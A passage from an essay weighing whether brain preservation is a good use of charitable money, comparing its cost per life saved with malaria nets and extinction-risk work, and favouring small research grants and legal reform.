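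McKenzie replies that people are not interchangeable. Fear of involuntary death makes life worse, and each death harms those who loved the person. Preservation could ease both harms if people found it credible. These benefits are real but far smaller than 10,000 years of life. If preserving someone for $10,000 gave her and her family comfort worth one QALY in total, it would cost 100 times as much per QALY as malaria nets. The comfort might also depend on relatives believing that revival is more likely than the evidence supports.

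The objection is easier to answer on other moral views. On the person-affecting view, a new person's happiness does nothing to make up for the loss to someone who died, so each revival has its full value. Someone who thinks satisfying existing people's wishes matters most also has reason to prefer one long life to several short ones, because most people strongly want not to die. Even on the impersonal view, revival adds a life if the future society has resources to spare. But someone who holds this view and expects that society to fill all its space should value preservation mainly for its effect on existential risk.

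### Whether the money would do more elsewhere

A reader of McKenzie's 2022 post compared preservation with direct work on extinction, counting only present people. Lowering the risk by 0.01 percentage points would save an average of 800,000 of the 8 billion people alive. If that cost between $100 million and $1 billion, each life saved would cost $125 to $1,250. Preservation by the cheapest method would cost more, at $1,500 per person, even if revival were certain. McKenzie basically agreed that if someone could identify a way to reduce extinction risk at that cost, it would be a better use of marginal funds than the direct effects of preservation.

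He is right, though nobody has shown that a project can reliably cut risk so cheaply. If a $100 million programme had only the 3% chance of success in the earlier prevention example, each life saved would cost about $4,000. Liquid storage would match that cost if it gave people about a 37% chance of revival, which is far above any estimate that deserves confidence. The comparison also assumes that people who escape extinction live as long as people who are revived. That is plausible if the danger is a failed launch of superintelligence and a successful one would cure ageing. It is less plausible for a pandemic. A shelter could also save humanity while nearly everyone now alive died.

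The woman of 70 has $10,000 to give. It would save nearly three lives on average if spent on malaria nets, and about two and a half if given to the prevention fund. Spent instead on preservation in liquid, it would cover six or seven people, which at a 5% chance of revival means saving about a third of a life on average. She can still pay for her own preservation as a personal expense, but paying for someone else's is a poor use of her charity budget.

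Preservation could also be worth funding because it might slow AI development. Spending $1 billion on it would do as much good as the most expensive direct programme in that comparison if it had a 1% chance of making societies patient enough to cut extinction risk by one percentage point. A 1% chance looks too high if superintelligence arrives within a few years, given the rivalry with China and the low uptake of preservation, but it is easier to defend if superintelligence is decades away.

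Small research grants are a better prospect than paying for preservations now. Two senior researchers told McKenzie there was effectively no chance that a government agency would fund this work soon, so a private donor could pay for experiments that would not otherwise happen. One proposal is to identify the information needed to simulate an individual roundworm, then check whether current methods preserve that information. McKenzie also wants people to be allowed to opt out of the legal delays that can follow an unexpected death and leave the brain to decay for hours. Changing the law would take political effort but little money, and it would help people who have already chosen preservation even if it did nothing to slow AI.
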